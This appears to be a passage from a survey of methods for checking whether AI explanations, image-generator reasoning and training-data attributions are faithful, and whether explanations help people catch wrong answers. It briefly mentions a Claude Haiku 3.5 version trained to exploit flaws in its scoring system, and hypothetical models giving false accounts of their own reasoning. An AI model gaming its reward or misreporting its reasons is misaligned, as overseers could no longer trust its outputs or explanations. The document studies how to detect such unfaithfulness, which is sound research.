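The most thorough test so far, *UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), covers eight open models. It used prompts that require reasoning, such as a story in which the number of objects changes several times and the model has to draw the final state. Each model's reasoning ended with a refined prompt that described the intended picture. *UReason* compared pictures generated with no reasoning, after the full reasoning, and from the refined prompt alone. The table shows the percentage of correct pictures for some of the models.

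| Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Refined prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 6.6% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
| UniCoT-v2 | 4.2% | 23.4% | 62.0% |
| UniCoT | 8.2% | 22.0% | 48.6% |
| T2I-R1 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 24.2% |
| UniMoE2 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 14.4% |

The reasoning affected the pictures, since accuracy rose for every model. But the refined prompt didn't fully determine Bagel's pictures, because removing the rest of the text more than tripled its accuracy. Length explains only a small part of this increase, as repeating the refined prompt eight times lowered Bagel's accuracy by just six points. The original prompt and the earlier reasoning must therefore have influenced the pictures in ways not stated in the refined prompt.

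Bagel's reasoning was correct 93.4% of the time, but only 17.8% of its pictures were correct, so about three quarters of its answers must have combined correct text with a wrong picture. In those cases, the text describes what the picture should show rather than what it does show. A match between text and picture is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the prompt alone might have produced the same picture.

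To test whether the reasoning affects the image, a checker can change one detail of the reasoning and keep the prompt the same. *ReasonGen-R1* (2025) changed details such as the lighting or the background and found that the pictures changed accordingly. It presents these results as qualitative evidence and gives no success rate. A stronger test would repeat each change over many seeds and include changes that should make no visible difference.

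Other tests measure whether reasoning improves pictures. In *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), writing out reasoning first raised scores on a 100-point scale by 6.1 points for Bagel and 7.4 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview. Reasoning that improves a picture must affect it, but the text could still misstate which details mattered. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) examines where the reasoning takes place when a generator answers a question written on the canvas. Among other conditions, it compares letting the model reason in text first with giving it the answer in the prompt.

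There seems to be no published test of whether the leading closed generators' reasoning text is faithful. Yang and colleagues left out systems such as Google's Nano Banana Pro because it is unclear whether one model both writes the text and draws the picture. An outsider can't run the substitution test on such a system unless the service lets users edit the reasoning before the drawing starts.

Some generators may not write any reasoning that a checker could test. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Control for Reasoning-Guided Unified Image Generation*, trained a version of Bagel to plan, draft and correct a picture entirely in its internal states. They altered those states and concluded that the generator uses them. The researchers chose the stage labels "plan", "draft", "diagnosis" and "refine" when they designed the training, so someone would still have to test whether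 each stage matches its label.

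## Testing claims about which training data shaped an output

Attributing an output to particular training examples implies that the model would not have produced the same output without them. If 500 Japanese prints supposedly gave the fox its woodblock style, the direct test is to retrain the model without those prints. Retraining takes so much compute that most researchers in the area look for ways to avoid it.

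### Retraining without the named examples

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, ran the test on a diffusion model trained on MSCOCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs:

1. Generate a picture from a caption and a fixed starting noise.
2. Have an attribution method name the K most influential training images, where K is 500, 1,000 or 4,000.
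3. Train a new model from scratch without those images.
4. Measure how much worse the new model represents the original picture, and how different a picture it generates from the same caption and noise.
5. Compare the results with those of models trained without K random images.

The first measurement in step 4 uses the training loss L, the model's average error when it predicts the noise added to a picture:

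ΔL = L(picture, retrained model) − L(picture, original model)

Removing random images raised the loss by about 0.0035, whether 500 or 4,000 were removed, so most of that rise probably comes from retraining itself. Removing the 500 images identified by the researchers' own method raised the loss by 0.0056. To raise it that much by removing random images, they would have had to remove about 57,500, almost half the dataset.

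The regenerated pictures should also be compared with the random baseline. Their CLIP similarity to the originals was 0.73 after 500 named images were removed, not much lower than the 0.79 after random removal. It fell to 0.64 when 4,000 named images were removed.

A retrained model might also have become worse at everything. To check, Wang and colleagues used 40 of the retrained models at each value of K to generate pictures from other captions. With 4,000 images removed, similarity to the original model's output was 0.61 for the target picture, but 0.83 for pictures with related captions. For unrelated captions it stayed at 0.79 regardless of how many images were removed, so the damage was fairly specific to the target picture.

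Training one of these models takes about 16 hours on an A100 data-centre processor, and each combination of picture, method and K needs its own model. The MSCOCO experiments took about 77,000 processor hours in total. The results are averages over 110 pictures, which is enough to compare methods. Someone with a single disputed picture would need several retrained models to separate the effect of the images left out of training from ordinary variation between training runs.

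### Building cases with a known answer

In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), an overlapping team, Wang, Efros and colleagues, had earlier avoided retraining by adding images instead of removing them. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one photograph of an object, or on a small set of pictures in one style, then generated new pictures of that object or in that style. The added images must have influenced the results, so a good attribution method should rank them above other training images. Each fine-tuning took about six minutes, and they made more than 18,000 models and 4 million pictures.

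One test used general-purpose image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, to search for the added images among a million others. The encoders' ten closest matches included 19% to 55% of the added object photographs, but only 17% to 23% of the added style images. Random guessing would find about one in 100,000. Training the encoders on the new dataset improved these figures.

The improvement hardly carried over to the retraining test. Removing the 500 images chosen by the encoder DINO raised the loss by 0.0048 both before and after this extra training. The known answers are also incomplete, because the original training images influence the generated pictures too. A handful of images that a model has just been fine-tuned on probably has a much stronger effect than a few among millions. When the researchers fine-tuned on 1,000 unrelated photographs, their benchmark scores predicted less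 accurately how well an encoder would find those photographs.

### Unlearning the generated picture

Removing each training image in turn would require one new model per image. The 2024 method reverses the roles. It makes the model unlearn the generated picture, then checks which training images the model now represents worse:

score of training image z = L(z, model after unlearning) − L(z, original model)

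Training the model only to maximise its error on the picture would make it forget much else as well. The method therefore penalises changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the training data, and alters only the parts of the network that connect words to the picture. Without the penalty, the images the method identified were no more influential than random ones.

The reversal assumes that the training images a model loses when it unlearns a picture are also the ones it needed to make that picture. The retraining test supports this on average, since the unlearning method raised the loss slightly more than any rival, including the gradient-based D-TRAK. But when the researchers compared the regenerated pictures pixel by pixel, D-TRAK's choices caused the larger change at every K. The best method therefore depends on whether the checker measures loss or pixel changes.

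### From two hours to a fraction of a second

Unlearning a picture takes minutes, but measuring the loss on every training image takes hours. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) used an improved version of the unlearning method to rank the 10,000 most similar-looking training images for each of 5,000 generated pictures. They then trained a small network to turn images and captions into vectors whose closeness predicts those ranks. To explain a new picture, the system only has to find the nearest vectors.

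The table shows the time per picture and the rise in loss, in thousandths, after retraining.

| How the images were chosen | Time | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similarity, before training | 18.6 ms | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| Similarity, after training | 18.7 ms | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning | 2.28 h | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Unlearning, improved | 2.28 h | 5.8 | 10.7 |

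The fast method is about 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK and 440,000 times faster than unlearning, with a modest loss of accuracy. Generating a picture took 21.5 seconds, so attribution now takes much less time than generation. However, similarity alone gives about 60% of the improved teacher's advantage over random removal. Many influential images simply look like the output or have similar captions.

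Wang and colleagues also applied the fast method to Stable Diffusion, with candidates from a set of 400 million images. Retraining that model was impractical, so they tested only whether the fast method matched the teacher's ranking. If the teacher is wrong at that scale, the fast method will reproduce its errors. It also learns only the order of the images, so it can't show how much the top-ranked image mattered.

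Other methods don't examine the model at all. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) combines visual similarity with a database of artists, movements and teachers. On a set of paintings, it predicted the effects of retraining better than similarity alone did and came closer to methods that use gradients. But such a method would list the same influences even if a person had made the picture, so its list is only a guess. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) instead compares images using the diffusion model's own activations.

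### Why an unjustified formula scored better

D-TRAK belongs to a family of methods based on influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining:

change in m ≈ (1/N) · ∇m · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here m is the quantity the checker measures about the output, N is the number of training examples, and ℓ is the loss on the training example being tested. The gradients ∇m and ∇ℓ give the rates at which m and ℓ change with each parameter. H describes the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move if the example were missing. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so all practical methods approximate it.

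For a diffusion model, the natural choice for both gradients is the training loss, ‖predicted noise − true noise‖², which the earlier method TRAK uses when applied to these models. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, instead tried ‖predicted noise‖², which doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. They had no theoretical reason to expect this to work, but it raised the linear datamodeling score, here based on retraining with random subsets of the data, from 15.9% to 25.7% on generated pictures from a small photo dataset and from 20.0% to 26.5% on paintings. When they varied the balance between predicted and true noise in the formula, the theoretically correct balance scored worst.

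The new formula, D-TRAK, also did better than TRAK in a test that removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images and retrained the model. For the paintings, the median similarity between pictures generated before and after retraining was 0.84 with TRAK's choices removed and 0.77 with D-TRAK's, so removing D-TRAK's choices changed the pictures more.

Researchers have since proposed several explanations. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) attributes the problem to random noise in the standard loss, which makes its gradients unreliable unless they are averaged many times. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard loss makes the wrong comparison. It measures how far each model's prediction is from the true noise, so if two models are wrong by the same amount in different directions, the loss is the same for both. D-TRAK's formula removes the true noise but reduces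 the prediction to one number. The method in *Diffusion Attribution Score* compares the two models' predictions directly, and it outscored D-TRAK.

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, point out that in TRAK the choice of loss also affects the approximation of H. With a better approximation, the standard loss beat D-TRAK in all their settings. But they also found a similarly puzzling result. Putting the training loss into the formula predicted changes in one estimate of a picture's probability better than putting in that estimate itself. D-TRAK's change also does not always help. When Wang and colleagues made it in their unlearning method, removing 1,000 images raised the loss by 0.0051 instead of 0.0067.

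These results suggest that errors in different parts of a formula can partly cancel out. A derivation typically assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing an example has a small, roughly linear effect. Large neural networks may satisfy neither assumption, so correcting one part of the formula can make the whole less accurate. A derivation is a good reason to try a method, but the only way to check the method's answers is to retrain the model.

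A high score also needs checking on new data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the changes in D-TRAK were chosen because they raised the linear datamodeling score. The MSCOCO retraining test is independent evidence that D-TRAK works, although D-TRAK did worse than unlearning at finding the added images in fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. TRAK and D-TRAK also depend heavily on a constant that stabilises the calculation. Tuning this constant requires retraining many models, which these methods are supposed to avoid.

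### Why a matching passage is not a cause

For text, m can be the log-probability of the response. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the approach to large language models, but finding the influential examples still requires going through a large amount of training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider this intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens, and in *OLMoTrace* (2025) they instead search for training text that matches the response.

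OLMoTrace works with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public. It finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in that data, keeps those with the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole prompt and response. A sorted index lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. In one example, it traced a phrase about Seattle's Space Needle being built for the 1962 World's Fair to documents containing the same words.

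An influence function estimates what would change if a document were missing from the training data, although the estimate may be poor. A text match shows only that the training data contained the words. Liu and colleagues searched for matches because matching documents are likely to be influential, but they warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it. They tested whether the documents were on topic, not whether they influenced the response. A language model rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

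Suppose the flood summary contains the words "burst its banks", and the tool shows ten old news reports with that phrase. Thousands of others may contain it too, and the model would almost certainly have written the same words without those ten. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), which uses a similar tool, keeps only rare stretches of text because common phrases match many documents by chance. It also points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the training data.

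A document can also influence a response without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks up the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly they ranked the true source. Paraphrased prose would probably cause a similar problem.

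Matches may also be scarce where an explanation matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the moral judgements of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and found 86% of the copied tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are short, so they would contain few copied tokens anyway. Still, a user who wants to know why the model condemned an action would learn mostly where some of the surrounding wording occurs in the training data.

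Showing that the matching training text influenced the output would require the same retraining test as for pictures. That test is feasible for a small language model but far too expensive to run routinely on a large one.

### When examples can replace each other

Even a perfect retraining test can be misleading about examples that resemble many others. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 woodblock prints, and any 300 are enough to teach the style. Removing the 500 highest-scoring prints still leaves enough for the fox to look much the same, but removing all 1,000 destroys the style. Each print would seem to have no influence if tested alone, as with sentences that repeat the same death toll.

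Larger training sets probably make this more common. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, with enough training data, the probability of a generated picture hardly depended on which random half of the data they removed. The remaining half still contains about half of every style, so removing a well-chosen group could still have an effect. But the finding does make a failed test weak evidence against an attribution, since the model may have used the named examples even if it didn't need them.

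Most attribution methods make the problem worse because they score images separately and take the top K. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this misses interactions within groups. If either of two sets of prints is enough to teach a model the style, such a method might select half of each set and leave enough prints for the model to still learn it.

A checker can remove larger and larger groups of training images and retrain the model each time until the picture changes, or remove a group defined in advance, such as every work by one artist or every print in one style. The second option suits disputes about credit, but the result depends on what else is in the training set. If the set includes hundreds of good imitations of an artist's work, a model retrained without the originals may produce the same picture. Payment based on that result would give the artist nothing, even if the imitators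 had learned the style from the artist.

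## Testing the faithfulness tests themselves

A faithfulness test can itself be wrong. If an explanation of the flood summary scores 0.8 on some metric, the checker still doesn't know whether the metric scores true explanations higher than false ones. To find out, someone has to run the metric on cases where the cause of the output is already known.

### Making cases whose cause is known

One way to test a faithfulness test is to plant a cause during training, as researchers did when they trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in its scoring system. The cause of a particular output is then only partly known, because the model can still produce that output for other reasons. Researchers can also compile a short program into the weights of a small network, so that they know every step of its computation. But these networks do simple tasks like sorting a list, and a metric that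 works on them may fail on a model that writes summaries.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) instead controls a single step. It has a model produce an intermediate structure before deciding, and uses fixed code to compute the decision that structure implies. Suppose a model fills in a form with three yes-or-no criteria for a loan, and the rule is to accept only if all three answers are yes. If the model answers yes to all three and someone changes one answer to no, the decision should become a rejection. If the model actually decides from the application and not the form, its decision will usually match the original form but stay the same after the edit. The paper therefore counts a case as strongly faithful only if the decision matches the form both before and after the change.

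Another option is to generate the texts from a stated causal model, as Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) do in *LIBERTy*. They then know what else in a text should change when one concept changes, and can check an explanation's account of that concept against the tested model's responses to the two versions of the text.

Most of the evidence about metrics for explanations in words comes from editing what a model knows. It builds on a measure that Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) introduced for input attributions in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. The diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

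D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

For the unfaithful explanation v, they used random scores. Random words wouldn't work for an explanation in prose, since any metric could reject gibberish.

### Two edited models that give the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solve this problem by making two edited versions of a model. The first is edited to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and the second to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, although it is as fluent as the explanation that she is a lawyer and supports the same answer.

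The metric scores both explanations on one of the edited models. It gets 1 point if it scores the faithful explanation higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, so random scoring averages 0.5. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava make the edit with a sentence in the prompt and use prepared explanations that state the edited fact.

There are four tasks:

- Fact checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
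- In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …". One version knows Paris as the capital of France, while the other has been told that the capital is Lyon and can rely only on Paris being a French city.
- In the counting task, the model says how many of "apple, dog, grape" are fruit. The answer is two in both versions, but one of them classes the dog as a fruit and the apple as an animal.
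- The multi-step task has 200 questions, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. The versions disagree about one of the facts needed for the answer.

Four of the metrics alter the explanation and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls. Early Answering keeps only the first third of the explanation, Filler Tokens replaces the explanation with dots, and Adding Mistakes inserts errors. Paraphrasing rewords the explanation, so a small fall counts as a sign of faithfulness. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. The table gives each metric's diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

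| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
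| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Filler Tokens is the only metric that beats guessing on every task with both models. But at its lowest score, it still ranks the wrong explanation higher about four times in ten, which is too often to rely on it for judging a single explanation. The highest score in the table, 0.94 for CC-SHAP, comes from the task whose results Zaman and Srivastava call unreliable. If an edit has worked, the model should assign the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. This held for almost all of the fact-checking examples but fewer than half of the analogies, probably because the models had learned the real capitals too well for the edits to replace them.

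### Why the verdict changed between two versions of the paper

In a February 2025 draft, Zaman and Srivastava reported that no metric beat 0.5 on every task with both models. In the published version, Filler Tokens does, and the reasons for the change show how much the assessment of a metric depends on small choices.

The draft counted ties as failures. That gave Simulatability a score of 0.01 for fact checking with Qwen, compared with 0.50 in the published version, so the metric must have tied in nearly every case. Ties are to be expected because both explanations say that Rihanna isn't a singer, so they help equally in predicting the answer "no". This result doesn't count against the tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where observers predict answers to changed questions.

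Ties can't explain why Filler Tokens' score for fact checking with Gemma rose from 0.28 to 0.89. The published version counts only falls in the answer's probability, and it notes that results depend heavily on whether a metric also counts rises. This choice may account for much of the difference.

Implementation details also affect how well a test performs. With Qwen on fact checking, Filler Tokens scored 0.83 when it measured how much the probability changed, but only 0.50 when it recorded just whether the answer changed. It usually did better when three dots replaced the whole explanation than when three dots replaced each character.

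Because that last version puts the same three dots in place of either explanation, the comparison depends only on how confident the model is after reading each one. A model whose prompt describes Rihanna as a researcher may be less confident after reading that she is a lawyer. But in ordinary use, an unfaithful explanation need not contradict the model's knowledge. For example, Filler Tokens might not detect a model's false claim that it opened the flood summary with the deaths out of concern for the victims.

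The method also can't assess metrics that need the model to write a new explanation after the input changes, as most tests with planted cues do. All four tasks have one-word or multiple-choice answers, so they don't validate any test of explanations for summaries.

### When two metrics disagree

When the cause of an output is unknown, a checker can at least see whether two metrics agree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) applied two metrics to four models' explanations of their own answers.

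One metric comes from a framework called LExT. It averages three scores:

- the share of questions, which the model itself generates from the explanation, that it says the explanation can answer
- whether the model's answer changes when it reads a version of the explanation rewritten to support a different answer
- whether the model says it lacks information after losing the keywords it had named as important

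The other metric is an edit test. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer, then answers the question again in a new session with the edited explanation as context. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that answer.

On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the metrics gave opposite verdicts on 48.3% of explanations. The rate averaged 50.4% over six datasets and ranged from 36% to 67% across combinations of model and dataset.

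Some of this disagreement comes from how Dhaini and colleagues converted the LExT average into a pass or fail. They set the cut-off for each dataset and model so that roughly the top quarter of explanations would count as faithful. But on school maths problems, LExT passed at least 158 of Mistral-7B's 250 explanations, probably because many had exactly the cut-off score. The raw disagreement rate should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. If one metric passes half of all explanations and the other is unrelated to it, they will disagree half of the time, so a rate near 50% could mean that the two metrics are almost unrelated.

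Agreement between the two metrics wouldn't prove much either, because an explanation can score well on both without describing how the model reached its original answer. An explanation usually contains the answers to questions derived from it, whether or not it is true. The edit test shows that a model follows the text it is given, so a model that follows any text would always pass.

The choice of metric still has practical effects. Dhaini and colleagues used each metric's highest-scoring explanations as worked examples in prompts. Compared with randomly chosen explanations, those selected using LExT lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on the maths problems by 5.7 points, and those selected using the edit test lowered it by 40.5 points. This experiment measured how useful the explanations were as examples, so it doesn't show which metric is better at detecting faithfulness.

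A metric can also distinguish two models reliably and still rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several metrics on two models, one of which was expected to be more faithful. All the metrics found a significant difference, but one, based on blocking the model's attention to parts of the text, ranked the model expected to be less faithful first. That expectation was based on whether the models' reasoning mentioned what influenced them, and this standard is disputed. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that failing to mention a hint isn't enough to prove reasoning unfaithful.

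Some metrics measure only resemblance, while others measure causal effect. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looks for concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons first. A large overlap doesn't show that those concepts produced the answer, so the paper removes them from the activations and measures how far the answer's probability falls. If the probability hardly falls, the overlap is poor evidence of faithfulness.

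### Faithfulness relative to interventions and a tolerance

Part of the trouble is that "faithful" has no fixed meaning until someone says which changes an explanation should predict, and how closely. A proposal from the company Guide Labs builds both into the definition. For Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an attribution is faithful only with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It must meet two conditions:

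- Agreement: for every intervention in the family, |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ, where the change is in the output's logit.
- Validity: the model's training included inputs or internal states like the ones that the interventions create.

Suppose an attribution predicts that masking the police sentence will lower the logit of "Twelve" by 2.0, but the logit falls by 1.7. The attribution agrees with the model at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 0.1. It may also agree when one sentence is masked but not when two are. This definition gives a way to state the degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and task, that Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for.

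The validity condition addresses the problem that deleting text can produce input unlike anything in training. Madsen and colleagues meet it by changing the training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so it has seen a great many texts with parts missing. Its predictions also pass through a layer of concepts with names that people can read, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The logit of a token y is a sum:

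logit of y = Σ (contribution of concept c to y) + remainder

They call a model "inherently interpretable" only if it meets three conditions in addition to agreement and validity. The concepts must be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate, and together they must account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In training runs covering a thousandfold range of compute, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. The measures of interpretability improved. The largest model has only 8 billion parameters, so any claim about models as large as the leading ones is a projection.

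Some of the agreement is guaranteed because the researchers designed the layer so that the concepts' contributions add up to the logit. They would still add up if every concept had the wrong name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's score correctly predicts what happens when someone changes it, but its name misleads the reader. The sum also covers only the last step of the computation, so it can show that a concept raised the probability of "died" but not why the earlier layers activated that concept.

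The input scores have a similar limit. A token's score is the measured effect of masking that token, so it can't be wrong about that change. Testing the scores properly requires masking several tokens together, and a repeated death toll would then cause the same problem as before. For training data, the model only retrieves similar examples, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim these examples influenced the output.

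The main objection is that most deployed models are not built this way. The usual training on next-token prediction doesn't include masked text or create a layer of named concepts, and an outsider can't add either to a closed model. Madsen and colleagues say their approach also works in fine-tuning, with weaker guarantees. But fine-tuning produces a different model, and an explanation of the new model may not be true of the one that wrote the disputed summary.

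For existing models, a checker can still specify the interventions and the tolerance, then test for agreement within that tolerance. Whether the interventions are valid remains an open question, and the choice of intervention can decide the result, as the reversals between deletion and replacement in ICE showed.

### When a language model can replace human annotators

A language model can safely replace people in reading the outputs of these tests for some questions but not others. It can check whether a new flood summary mentions the deaths, because the answer is in the text. But like human raters, it can't determine whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Dhaini and colleagues rejected language-model judges of faithfulness because they mainly assess surface quality.

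Madsen and colleagues made a similar distinction when they built their library of concepts. A language model rated how well each label fitted a passage on a scale from 1 to 5, and people rated a smaller sample. The two sets of ratings were correlated, but people's were about 0.4 points higher. A constant gap matters little when comparing two methods, though it changes how many labels pass a fixed threshold. They also ran a separate human study to test whether people would recognise the concepts at all, since a language model may rate another model's fluent label highly even if it means nothing to a reader.

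A checker can use the same design for summaries by having people label a random sample of the judge's cases. The sample should include outputs from before and after the change under test, in case the judge's errors depend on the change. With 100 labelled cases and 90% agreement, the margin of error on the agreement rate is about ±6 points, so the judge's results can't show whether an effect of two or three points is real.

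Asking the judge to justify its verdicts is a poor substitute for this comparison. In *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, Terentowicz and colleagues (2025) studied evaluators that mark passages to explain their scores. They altered these explanations to see whether the scores changed accordingly, and found that several popular evaluators did not consistently give faithful explanations.

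### What a report of a check should state

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use input attributions. They argue that every such method makes assumptions, and they trace disagreements between methods to five choices that authors often leave unstated. The last column applies these choices to the flood summary.

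| Choice | What it settles | Flood summary |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for part of the input to be absent | Deleting a sentence, or replacing it with another |
| Reference | What the result is compared with | The score with no article at all |
| Path | The route from the reference to the real input | Needed only for methods that add up gradients along the way |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | Random halves of the forty sentences |
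| Conservation rule | What total the method passes back through the network | Needed only for methods that work backwards layer by layer |

These choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They say that asking which explanation is correct is usually a mistake, because each method measures something different. This no longer applies once a report specifies its choices. If it says that the scores predict the effect of deleting single sentences, anyone with access to the model can check by deleting some.

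Their survey covers models whose output is already a single number. For free text, researchers also have to state which part of the output they are explaining and which scalarizer they use. If the test involves sampling or a judge, they need to report the number of runs, the variation between runs on unchanged input, and the judge's error rate.

Here is an invented example of a report on the flood summary. The claim is that the police sentence led the model to write "Twelve people died when the river burst its banks". The score is the total log-probability of those words, with any earlier text held fixed. The attribution predicted that removing the police sentence would lower the score by 11, and the checkers set a tolerance of 3 before running the test. Deleting the sentence lowered the score by 12, and replacing it with a neutral sentence lowered it by 9. Deleting or replacing any one of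 the other 39 sentences never lowered it by more than 1. The checkers did not remove sentences in pairs, and they tested only one version of one model.

The report should also include the test's record on cases with a known cause, or state that there is no such record, which will usually be true for explanations of summaries and pictures. Sun concludes that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks, so a good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that the test works on summaries or pictures.

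## Whether citations and explanations help people check an output

Most readers of the flood summary care much more about whether twelve people died than about how the model came to say so. A citation or explanation is useful to them if it helps them tell a right statement from a wrong one with less work than reading the article's forty sentences. Researchers can measure this by giving people a mixture of right and wrong outputs and counting how many wrong ones they catch.

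### Why an explanation has to make the answer checkable

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Their standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

If an AI answers that there is a way through a maze, a person without an explanation would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the path, they can follow it in a few seconds. A drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, so this check can confirm the answer but not refute it. A path to one exit also doesn't help much if the question is which of three exits is nearest, because the person still has to find the routes to the other two.

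The same kind of explanation can therefore work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence in a trusted source can be enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may have hated everything else. In the flood summary, readers can confirm the death toll from the police sentence, but no single sentence can show them that the summary left out nothing important.

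Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. An unfaithful explanation is good enough if it allows a check, and a faithful one, such as a long list of a model's numerical weights, may be no help at all. In one of their examples, Avery classifies 80% of images correctly and the AI only 10%, but Avery can always tell when the AI is right. Avery accepts those answers and works out the rest alone, so the expected accuracy is

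0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in only five, and all five showed complementary performance. Twenty-one of the other 24 did not. In the remaining three, complementary performance also occurred when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but five successes are not many, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Newer experiments with language models provide a more independent test.

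### Two experiments with wrong answers mixed in

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last row of the table is calculated from the reported averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

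| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The explanations were the fastest to use, but people who read them missed more than half of the errors. They were far worse at catching errors than people who read the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) or the paragraphs (by 1.78). This difference hardly appears in overall accuracy, because they also accepted nearly all of the right answers. The explanations increased their trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although they trusted the explanations themselves no more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

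The paragraphs cut checking time by more than a quarter without a significant loss of accuracy, as Fok and Weld's theory would predict. They worked less well for answers that combined information from several places, such as a list of threats to a species. For these, the full article gave the highest accuracy, though its lead over the paragraphs was not statistically significant.

The design may exaggerate the harm explanations do. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and judge whether it was correct. But they prompted that AI to justify the answer, and it only sometimes flagged a wrong one. The result therefore applies to one-sided explanations, and an AI that had really checked the answers might have helped more.

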